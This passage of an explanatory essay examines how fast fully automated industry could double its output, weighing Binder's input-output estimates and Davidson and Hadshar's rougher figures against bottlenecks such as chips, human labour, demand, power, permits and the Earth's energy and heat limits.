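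Binder estimated how much they would take with the Ramsey model, a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's preferred growth rate is

(*g* − *ρ*)/*η*,

where *g* is the von Neumann growth rate and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The last term, *η*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a *ρ* of 0.10 and an *η* of 1.5. With these values, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 at emergency utilisation and from 0.95 to 0.57 at 168 hours a week. In both cases, the economy still reinvests more than half of its output.

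The result is sensitive to *η*. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1. With *η* = 1, growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.49, and the economy would double in 1.4 years instead of 2.2. Binder also expects competition between firms and between countries to push reinvestment above the planner's choice. In his later essay, he makes the simpler assumption that the economy reinvests half its output, and gets a doubling time of 20 months.

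If people consume a constant share of output, even a small one, the amount they consume doubles as often as the economy does. The numbers refer to physical output, and Binder does not convert them into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

### Other countries

The US might be unusually good at reproducing its own capital, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He used coarser tables with 45 industries and assumed free labour, current working hours and no lags.

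Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54 (a doubling time of 1.3 years). Binder excluded Ireland, at 1.14, because multinational companies book profits there that they earn elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, at 0.92, because its capital data look faulty. The US rate is also 0.54 with these coarse tables, compared with 0.61 with the detailed ones. Coarse tables give lower rates because they average together industries that need very different amounts of capital.

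This makes it unlikely that the result depends on something specific to the US. But it doesn't cover China, the world's largest manufacturer, and it can't reveal an error in the method, because the method is nearly the same for every country.

Binder had capital data for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the model gives each of the 398 industries in the detailed US tables the average capital needs of its group. This average could hide a product that needs exceptionally expensive plant. The model also treats the US as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that the US could make the goods it now imports with about as much capital as American firms use for similar goods.

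### Two simpler estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two rougher estimates in their 2025 research note for Forethought. Both came to about a year.

The first compares the value of physical capital with what it produces:

doubling time ≈ value of capital ÷ value added per year.

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to its own capital. (The note gives these amounts in billions, and its summary table prints the ratios for both estimates upside down. Opportimes (2026) reports the Commerce Department's value-added figure for 2022 as $2,650 billion, and NIST's *U.S. Production* puts the 2025 figure at $2.9 trillion.)

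Davidson and Hadshar then adjusted their two-year estimate for factors they had left out. Human labour makes up very roughly half of the costs, and robots would cost something too, but they thought that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also guessed that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments brought their estimate to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from AI management, and Binder's basic calculation includes no comparable speed-up.

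The ratio also covers only manufacturing and leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and construction firms that manufacturers depend on. It describes the whole supply chain only if those suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value added as manufacturers do. It isn't independent evidence for Binder's result, because it uses data from the same government agency, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method.

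The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot:

payback time = cost of the robot ÷ value of its work per year.

The note assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does six times as much work as a person, because it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year, so the robot's work is worth $240,000 a year and the robot pays for itself in five months.

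Davidson and Hadshar thought five months was too short for two reasons. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to pay for themselves about ten times faster. Building factories quickly also costs more, and doubling in five months would mean building them in weeks instead of one to two years. These problems become manageable at a doubling time of one to two years, which cheap AI labour might halve to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on their first one.

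They were also less certain than "about a year" suggests. In the appendix to their note, they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". They cite as precedents solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Why payback time differs from doubling time

A stock of machines can double in less time than one machine takes to pay for itself, because the machines bought with its earnings also earn. If a machine earns its own cost in *T* years and the owner immediately spends all the earnings on more machines, the stock grows at a rate of 1/*T* and doubles in 0.693*T* years. The manufacturing ratio above gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which would mean doubling in about 1.4 years, or 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital wore out each year.

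The second difference is larger and makes the doubling time longer than the payback time. A robot's payback time covers only the cost of the robot, but a growing economy also has to pay for everything the robot works with. In Binder's model, a $30,000 robot does work worth about $260,000 a year (at $30 an hour, around the clock) and pays for itself in six weeks. If robots needed nothing but other robots, their number would double in about four weeks. His economy takes around a year to double because each new robot also needs machine tools, a building, and steel and electricity from other plants.

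Suppose each robot needs $270,000 of other equipment and buildings, and that together they add $260,000 of value a year. Each additional robot then requires $300,000 of capital, including the robot itself, so the payback time is about 14 months instead of six weeks. Cheaper robots would hardly change this, because the other equipment and buildings make up nine-tenths of the cost.

The value of the robot's work is also uncertain. A wage of $30 an hour reflects a scarcity of workers. If robots multiplied faster than the machines they operate, an additional robot would have little to do, and its work would be worth much less than $260,000. A short payback time is a good reason to build the first robots, but it is weak evidence of how fast their number could grow from one million to two million.

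### The assumption about human labour

All these estimates assume that machines can already replace human labour in production. Binder assumes that robots can do any physical job in a mine or steelworks or on a building site, including repairs, and that data centres can do the work of engineers and managers. He assumes no other new technology, and argues that better production methods would make growth faster. But this automation would be a very large technological advance, and he acknowledges that current AI systems are not close to it.

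The assumption is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because the fast-growing part of the economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, metals and energy. That part could grow even if AI never replaced doctors, lawyers or babysitters, but it would still need every essential job in its supply chain to be automated.

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he says they may be right. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" in production would restrain growth even as AI automates more of the work.

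## What could slow or prevent that growth?

Some obstacles would only delay an industrial explosion, while others would cap it. If industry doubles every year, a three-year delay means it reaches each level of output three years later. A cap at 20 times present output ends the growth after a little more than four doublings, however fast they come. Most of the physical obstacles look like delays. The more likely caps are work that machines can't do, limits on what people want, and political refusal.

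### The wrong mix of industries

The US makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to start growing at the rates in the previous section. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to change this mix.

He begins with a simple case. Investors divert a share *s* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and so grows at the von Neumann rate *g*. If capital is worth *κ* years of output, the new sector catches up with the old economy after

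(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gκ*/*s*) years.

About 13% of US GDP now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. At that share, total output doubles in about five years. At only 0.1% of GDP, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the share invested, *s*, is inside the logarithm.

The detailed model covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's plant to run and how much new plant to build. No industry can make more than its plant allows, and for every product

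new investment ≤ output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out plant − consumption.

The planner keeps consumption at or above today's level and looks for the path that leaves the largest possible economy, in the fastest-growing mix, at the end of the period. The turnpike theorem shows that almost any other long-term goal would give the same early path. For example, a planner who ultimately wants shoes should first build machine tools and steelworks, and turn to shoe factories only near the end.

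Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy doubles most slowly because it is already a large industry and each power station requires a lot of capital. Nothing else can grow far without energy, so Binder uses it as the measure of the whole economy. Energy takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present hours and 2.4 years if they run around the clock.

Those figures assume that new plants start work immediately. The next table adds construction delays and a limit on the share of output that the economy invests, with plants running around the clock.

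| Years until energy output reaches | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level, investing up to 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Four times, investing up to 50% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Twice today's level, investing up to 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Four times, investing up to 30% | 6.6 | 8.5 | over 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of output would not shorten that time, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster. Recycling old capital would save a few months at most, because most of the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the US are in use and many are houses.

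In his later essay, Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories during the boom.

In the model, the planner never builds the wrong factory and every job is open to machines from the first day, so a real transition would be slower. But firms would probably have started to make more robots and machinery before automation was complete, which would speed it up. These differences mostly affect when fast growth starts. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, because by then the economy has nearly the right mix.

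### Chips

Every robot needs computing, and production of advanced chips is hard to expand quickly. One reader of Binder's series thought this could be the main bottleneck. Binder, replying as djbinder, doubted it. He wrote that chips are a small share of the capital even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not looked into it in detail, and that his model might miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a broader industry. The reader still thought it depended on whether enormous spending could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling if not at the first.

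Chips could limit growth even if they are a small share of cost, because their supply might not grow fast enough. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots at a time, so 100 million robots would need about 27 million chips. His transition model has several times that many robots by the eighth year. The time needed to build chip factories makes it harder to expand supply. If chip output had to double every year and each factory took three years to build, the factories under construction would need seven times the capacity of those in operation. The firms that supply their equipment would have to expand even earlier.

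An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that such expansion isn't feasible soon, even with AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A new production process then needs one to two years of trial runs, because its thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody can fully simulate. The engineer thinks robots would add little, because leading-edge chip factories already need people only for maintenance and repairs.

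The engineer estimates that AI would raise the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to 17 or 18% over the next two to three years, though the essay calls this figure a guess. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four, which is far too slow for an economy that doubles every year or two. The delays listed in the essay are good evidence that chip output couldn't jump within three years. They are weaker evidence about the following decade, because most of these steps take no longer when many factories do them at the same time.

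Recent spending on chips has mostly raised their price. *The Chip Insider*, a semiconductor newsletter from TechInsights, reports that inflation is the main reason the chip market is growing, and that in constant dollars the market is growing by only 11%. But the newsletter also reports low growth in chipmaking equipment, so this is a poor test of what would happen if the industry tried to build many more factories.

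Robots could also rely less on advanced chips. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chip don't require ASML's most advanced machines and should be easier to make in bulk. Better software would help too, because if the computing that a robot needs halved each year, the existing chips could run twice as many robots each year. The Samsung engineer leaves open whether better algorithms could make limits on chip manufacturing largely irrelevant. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay growth than to cap it, but the delay could be long.

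### Work that only people can do

Work that still needs people could limit growth. If machines take over 95% of the work in every product and the number of workers is fixed, those workers can all move to the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as many workers as before. Output can rise to about 20 times its all-human level, but no further. In general, the cap is 1 divided by the share of work that still needs people, so output can reach 100 times its all-human level if that share is 1%, and five times if it is 20%.

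Binder makes the same calculation but finds it reassuring. Twentyfold growth would already transform the world, and he thinks people would probably have learned to automate the rest by then.

His argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. If only a quarter of them could, output would stop growing at a little under six times the original level until others had trained. The cap also assumes that every product always needs the same proportion of human work. Manufacturers would have a strong reason to redesign products to need less, which would raise the cap.

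Only jobs in industry's own supply chain would limit replication in this way. If machines couldn't look after children, steelworks could still multiply, though the effect on GDP might be small. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs human labour, and the slow growth of that part of the economy dominates overall GDP growth. Economists call this cost disease. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell goes further, saying in Epoch AI's podcast interview *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity". So a forecast of slow GDP growth can be compatible with a very rapid increase in the number of factories.

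### Why economists disagree

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, while others discuss "explosive" growth of 30% or more a year. His figure is low because he treats AI as a tool for some existing tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by a tenth on a tenth of all work, output would rise by about 1%. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Trammell and Korinek (2023), among others, for the opposite case, in which AI automates everything.

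A standard equation shows why this assumption matters so much:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*).

Output depends on capital, labour and technology. If output scales with capital to the power 0.4 and the number of workers is fixed, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, and each further doubling of output takes more capital than the last. If machines can do all the work, they count as both capital and labour, so doubling them doubles output, and growth can continue at a steady rate.

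In a 2023 review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also accounted for research. Some of the additional machines would be AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise *A*. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the return on research, they found that growth would accelerate even if the exponent on everything that can be accumulated were as low as about 0.68, since the two add up to 1.

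The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied to them in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). It cited evidence that the productivity of US research halves every 13 years, and doubted that the 0.32 figure would hold as research expanded. This is a good objection to forecasts that rely on many new ideas, but Binder's calculation assumes none.

The reply also argues that steady growth requires an exponent, *α*, of exactly 1, and that growth eventually fades if *α* is even slightly lower. This is true, but the fading can take a long time. Ignoring wear, the growth rate is proportional to *K*^(*α* − 1), where *K* is the stock of machines. With *α* = 0.9, the growth rate halves only after the stock has grown about a thousandfold. With *α* = 0.7, it halves after tenfold growth, which would be a serious slowdown. Nobody knows the value of *α* for a fully automated economy.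 The objection is more about how far growth would go than whether it would start.

The think tank's essay compares AI workers to guest workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds very little. The comparison would fit an economy that built only robots, but in Binder's model, machine tools, buildings and power stations multiply along with the robots, so each robot has as much equipment as before.

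As Binder argues, full automation is the main assumption that divides the two camps, but it isn't the only one. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that growth could stay at 30% even if AI workers matched people in every respect, partly because people would still have to want the output.

### Who would buy the output?

The think tank argues that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outstrip consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities". A reader of Binder's series raised a similar objection, asking who would buy a car every other day.

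There is enough unmet demand for the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But many people might not have the money to buy what the machines made, because robots would compete for their jobs. Demand would therefore depend heavily on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

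Investment is also a source of demand, because a firm that builds a steelworks buys machinery, concrete and electricity long before anyone buys a car made from the steel. Morgan Stanley estimated that data-centre investment accounted for a quarter of GDP growth in 2025, and expected investment rather than consumption to drive growth for several years (Fortune, 2026). But investors build data centres because they expect customers later. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models a boom in which such expectations are too optimistic. The economy stays at a higher level of capital if investors install enough before they correct their beliefs, but the transition fails if they correct them too soon, even if the technology is real.

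Demand from rivalry between states wouldn't depend on consumers. A government that feared its neighbours could keep buying weapons, and the factories to make them, for as long as its neighbours did the same. The reader who asked about cars accepted this but thought it was a special case, and doubted that ordinary economic life would lead to such growth.

Limited demand would cap growth only if everyone who controlled the machines had as much as they wanted. Even if some owners stopped building, another who wanted a larger army or a colony on Mars could carry on. Limited demand is a strong objection to a forecast that consumer markets alone would support ten or twenty doublings, but a weak objection to the first three or four.

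### Power, permits and refusal

The data-centre boom has already tested how quickly industry can get electricity. According to Stratechery, C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors that his customers were short of chips, not power, because they had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier. Wei sells the chips, so he isn't neutral, but even by his account the preparations took years, and factories that nobody had planned for would not have that head start.

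Researchers from Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, say that companies complaining of energy bottlenecks just don't want to pay twice as much for power, according to the notes to *The 2045 Superintelligence Timeline*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. Data centres can afford to pay double. In Binder's model, electricity costs them only 3.8% of their revenue, so doubling the price would take about another 4%. It would hurt an aluminium smelter far more, because each tonne of metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the experience of data centres is only partial evidence about heavy industry.

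Permits can delay growth or limit its rate. If every factory needs a year of paperwork, firms can apply a year early and in large numbers, so growth starts later but can still be exponential. A limit on the number of approvals is much more restrictive. If regulators let a country add each year only as many factories as it had at the start, it would have 11 times as many after ten years, instead of the 1,024 times it would have if the number doubled every year. Limits on land for mines, power lines or solar farms would have the same effect. Automated factories would have a wider choice of sites, though, because they needn't be near a workforce.

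Binder doubts that a refusal to use the robots could last. If one US state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the US gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder also argues that competition makes low growth an unstable choice, and that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

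Even a small country that welcomed the robots would need chips, which depend on machines from a single company. This is hard to square with Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. A few governments could hold back growth elsewhere by restricting exports, at least until someone found another way to make the chips or do without them. Governments have shown they will use such powers. Binder mentions that the US temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, within days of its release. Restricting exports is easier than persuading every country to refuse the robots, but governments with a lead might use the restrictions to protect it instead of slowing growth.

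### From possible to likely

Binder's calculations show what an automated economy could do, but they don't estimate how likely one is to come about. History gives some reason for doubt. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, the sceptic points out that several transformative technologies have arrived since the Industrial Revolution without causing explosive growth. He still allows some chance of it, because growth has accelerated before and has occasionally reached double digits. The precedents are also imperfect, because electricity and computers made workers more productive but didn't enable factories to manufacture more workers.

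AI software has spread quickly so far, but industrial robots may take longer to adopt. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far. Binder says that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and he thinks slow adoption could at worst postpone an industrial explosion by a few years. But people can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon, with a computer they already own. By the Samsung engineer's estimate, a robot that maintains chipmaking equipment would need at least months of testing before a factory trusted it, because one wrong seal can cause enormous losses.

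## How fast could replication become with better technology?

Better technology could plausibly cut the doubling time of automated industry from about a year to several months, and perhaps eventually to weeks. The estimate of several months assumes production methods that factories have already used. A doubling time of weeks would need solar panels, batteries and factories that so far exist only in calculations. Predictions of days or hours rely on comparisons with living things, or on machines that build atom by atom, which nobody has made.

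### Costs that fall as production grows

If every machine and building took half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and industry would grow twice as fast. As manufacturers gain experience, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles, a pattern known as the experience curve. For replicating machines, this would make growth superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

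Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so their note for Forethought uses figures for other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (an investment firm's estimate, without raw data) | 1 |

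They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

The figure for chips looks wrong. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that chip costs typically fall by 20 to 30% per doubling of production, so halving them takes two or three doublings. The figures for chips and for the whole economy come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which measured how much research is needed for progress, not how much production.

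Suppose the first doubling takes a year, as in the earlier estimates, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the last three take nine months, so nine doublings take 5.25 years instead of nine. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, nine doublings would take about two years, and if it halved after every five, they would take seven. If the doubling time fell smoothly instead of in steps, still halving over every three doublings, nine doublings would take about 3.8 years.

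The pattern can't continue forever, because the three-doubling case would fit an unlimited number of doublings into six years. Davidson and Hadshar calculated how far it might go, starting with 100,000 humanoid robots and assuming that 5% of the sunlight hitting the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, which is about 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time is a few hours in their middle case and less than a second in their most aggressive case. The last figure is impossible, so in at least some of these cases the doubling time must level off long before then.

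The calculation also begins with a product that hardly exists yet. World industry already uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, so it could double only about nine times before reaching 10,000 terawatts, roughly 5% of the sunlight hitting the Earth. In the three-doubling case, industry's doubling time would by then have fallen to about six weeks, not a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that another kind of equipment could hold up growth if its cost fell more slowly than that of robots.

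Past experience curves may also overstate the improvement that rapid growth would bring, because they come from decades in which production, research and testing time all increased together. If costs fall mainly because engineers have years to find and fix problems, doing the same production in a few months would lower costs by less. The evidence of falling research productivity cited by the Foundation for American Innovation matters more here than for Binder's first estimate, which needed no new ideas. However, Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, so there would be far more researchers.

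### Faster methods that already exist

Binder first estimated growth with robots working in factories designed for people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, he calculates how fast the economy could grow if producers chose methods suited to cheap robot labour, still without new technology. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months if the economy reinvests all its output.

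The simplest saving, and the one Binder is most confident about, is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems. AI could also manage every plant more like the best ones are managed. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, though Binder thinks better management, research and computing could close only about a third of that gap.

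Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its working life. A less durable machine that costs less would be a better investment.

Cheap robots would make some old production methods attractive again. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but often ties up more capital per tonne of product. If labour is treated as free, the growth rate implied by the US data has more than halved since 1947. When robots are cheap, a steel mill with fifty robots and little machinery can be better than one with five robots and a lot of machinery. Binder let his model choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 industries whose products he could compare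 across the years.

| Production methods, with round-the-clock operation and construction lags | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9½ months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| With old methods as well, but no separate allowance for more labour | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

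The lower rows are less certain. An AI model, Claude, supplied Binder's limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get, and Binder says no measurements support them. Many older products also differ from their modern versions.

Fuel is a larger problem. Ignoring construction lags, Binder calculates that an economy with Part 3's robot workforce and no buildings for people would grow at a rate of 1.15 a year if it burned fossil fuels, but 0.48 if it ran on today's solar panels. The doubling time would rise from about seven months to seventeen. The better methods would therefore achieve little without fossil fuels, unless solar power also became much cheaper to build.

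In a comment on Binder's essay, Carl Feynman suggested that shrinking most machines to a fifth of their usual size, as in his Autofac, would give a larger gain in speed. The small size of the products would not be a problem, because the tiny economy could build full-sized machines once it had grown. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when shrunk.

### Energy payback

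A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy powered by such panels could not double in less than about seven days (0.693 × 10), even if nothing else limited its growth. Today's large solar installations have an energy payback time of about a year.

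Engineers can shorten replication time more by using less material than by using less energy per kilogram, which can't fall much further. Extracting a metal from its ore means breaking chemical bonds, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for this. The minimum for most materials is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

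*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* describes a solar power system designed this way. The panel is a plastic film with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year instead of 25. Machines would roll it out on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The system also includes iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. Binder calculates that the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in 10.4 days if making the materials takes as much energy as it does today, or in 3.4 days if it takes only the thermodynamic minimum.

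The factories that make the system also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time they have to pay it back. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates give

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1.

The term 154*g* represents the payback time, in days, that the factories add. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of delay at every step of the supply chain, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

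These figures show how fast the energy supply could grow, not the whole economy. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are longer. The design also depends on unproven parts. For example, a catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but experiments have run it for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, so a larger system would need other sources or a different panel.

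Fast replication also produces a lot of heat. Suppose a factory uses 50 megajoules to make each kilogram of new machinery, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat. If the factory makes its own weight in a year, it gives off about 1.6 watts per kilogram, similar to a human body. The figure rises to about 580 watts per kilogram if it takes a day, and about 14,000 if it takes an hour. Very small machines cool easily because they have a large surface for their weight, but a heap of them can lose heat only from its outside. The fastest replicators would have to spread out thinly or sit in moving water.

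### What living things show

Some organisms already replicate far faster than any of these designs. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes in a rich broth, and *Vibrio natriegens*, another bacterium, grows roughly twice as fast, according to The Climate Biotech Podcast's *Enabling Tools for Non-Model Organisms with Henry Lee*. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to animals, because animals have brains and can do more complicated things. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

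All of these organisms eat compounds that other organisms have already made. Bacteria in a broth take in ready-made sugars and amino acids, much as the Cornell robot took in finished cubes. A factory that starts from ore has to do all the earlier steps too. To make a tonne of copper, for example, it has to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock.

Plants and algae are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts. The Salk Institute (2021) calls *Wolffia*, a tiny floating duckweed, the fastest-growing plant known. Duckweeds typically double in one and a half to four and a half days, and the fastest algae in a couple of hours. One reader of Forethought's note argued that the payback time of solar panels would limit how fast factories could double. Another pointed to duckweed, which does show that a system powered by sunlight can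 copy itself in days.

But duckweed gets its raw materials dissolved in water, and it doesn't have to build much besides more duckweed. Salk Institute researchers study it partly to learn how plants trade growth against other functions, such as growing roots and resisting pests. An industrial system would face a much harsher trade-off because it also has to make steel, motors and chips. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or carry energy over long distances.

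Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could eventually double their numbers. A reader objected that evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible replicator, just as a cheetah doesn't show how fast a vehicle can go. The objection is right, so biology can't provide a firm speed limit. It also can't show that a system able to rebuild modern industry could replicate as fast as a fruit fly. One suggestion for avoiding this problem was to breed biological robots that multiply like flies, change shape as insects do, and then build ordinary factories. The robots might multiply in days, but the factories would still take the usual time to build.

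### Building atom by atom

Atomically precise manufacturing is the main proposal for making machines as small as the parts of a cell but from stronger materials. Freitas and Merkle trace one version to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that nothing in physics seemed to forbid arranging things atom by atom. He imagined a remote-controlled machine shop that builds a quarter-size copy of itself, which then does the same. After six steps, the tools would be about 1/4,000 of their original size, and a billion of the tiny lathes would together use less than 2% of the material in one full-size lathe.

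Feynman saw that each smaller shop would have to correct the errors of the one before, and that very small parts would stick together. Engineers have since made many tiny devices, though not by his method. In 1994 a Japanese company made a working car the size of a grain of rice. People assembled its 24 parts with a micromanipulator, and the car cost more than a full-sized luxury car.

Drexler proposed building up from molecules instead. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they join amino acids in an exact order to make a protein. Drexler argued that an artificial device could hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, so that the tool's position would determine which bond forms. Small machines can also work very quickly, because an arm a millionth as long, with its tip moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many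 strokes a second. He thought a factory full of such devices could make its own weight in hours.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that this could not work. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms near the bond, so controlling it would take many tiny "fingers", and there isn't room for them. The fingers are also made of atoms, so the atoms they carry would tend to stick to them. Drexler replied that his design would use one reactive tip at a time, not fingers. He cited ribosomes and other enzymes as evidence that precise chemistry doesn't require separate control of every atom.

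Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that such chemistry can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his machines would work without water, using reactions chosen for that setting. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can build precisely, but they are much weaker evidence that a dry machine could make a wide range of hard materials. Smalley and Drexler's exchange, which ended in 2003, couldn't settle that question without experiments.

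Experiments have shown some of the basic steps. Physicists have moved single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope since 1989, and such tips have since been used to make and break individual chemical bonds. But a single tip that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Useful production would require enormous numbers of tips, which is why Drexler's proposal depends on machines that make more machines. As of 2026, no laboratory is known to have built a machine that can make another machine atom by atom.

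Even if atomically precise manufacturing worked, it would need energy. Binder calculates that a system that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and cables would face the same physical limits as any others. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if tiny machines did everything on the spot, using only the sunlight that fell on them. According to Forethought's summary, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such machines would take a few days or weeks to double.

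### The Earth's ceiling

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,700 times the power people now use. Energy use could therefore double only 12 or 13 times before it equalled that sunlight.

Waste heat would become a serious problem much earlier. Today's energy use releases about 0.035 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. After seven doublings, it would release about 4.5 watts, slightly more than the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to raise temperatures by about 3°C. After nine doublings, it would release 18 watts. A civilisation that ran on nuclear power or fusion would therefore have to stop increasing its energy use at about a hundred times today's level, or accept severe warming.

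Solar power on the ground adds less heat, because the land would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes mainly from putting dark panels on pale ground. But solar power needs space. Binder's thin panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, which is between eight and nine doublings from today.

Faster replication would bring industry to this ceiling sooner but would not raise it much. If today's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the amount that panels covering the land could supply in a little over eight years, or in less than nine months if it doubled every month. Industry could use energy somewhat more efficiently, but there is little room for improvement in producing bulk materials such as iron and aluminium. To keep doubling, industry would have to collect its energy and release its heat off the Earth.

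## How could self-replicating industry spread through space?

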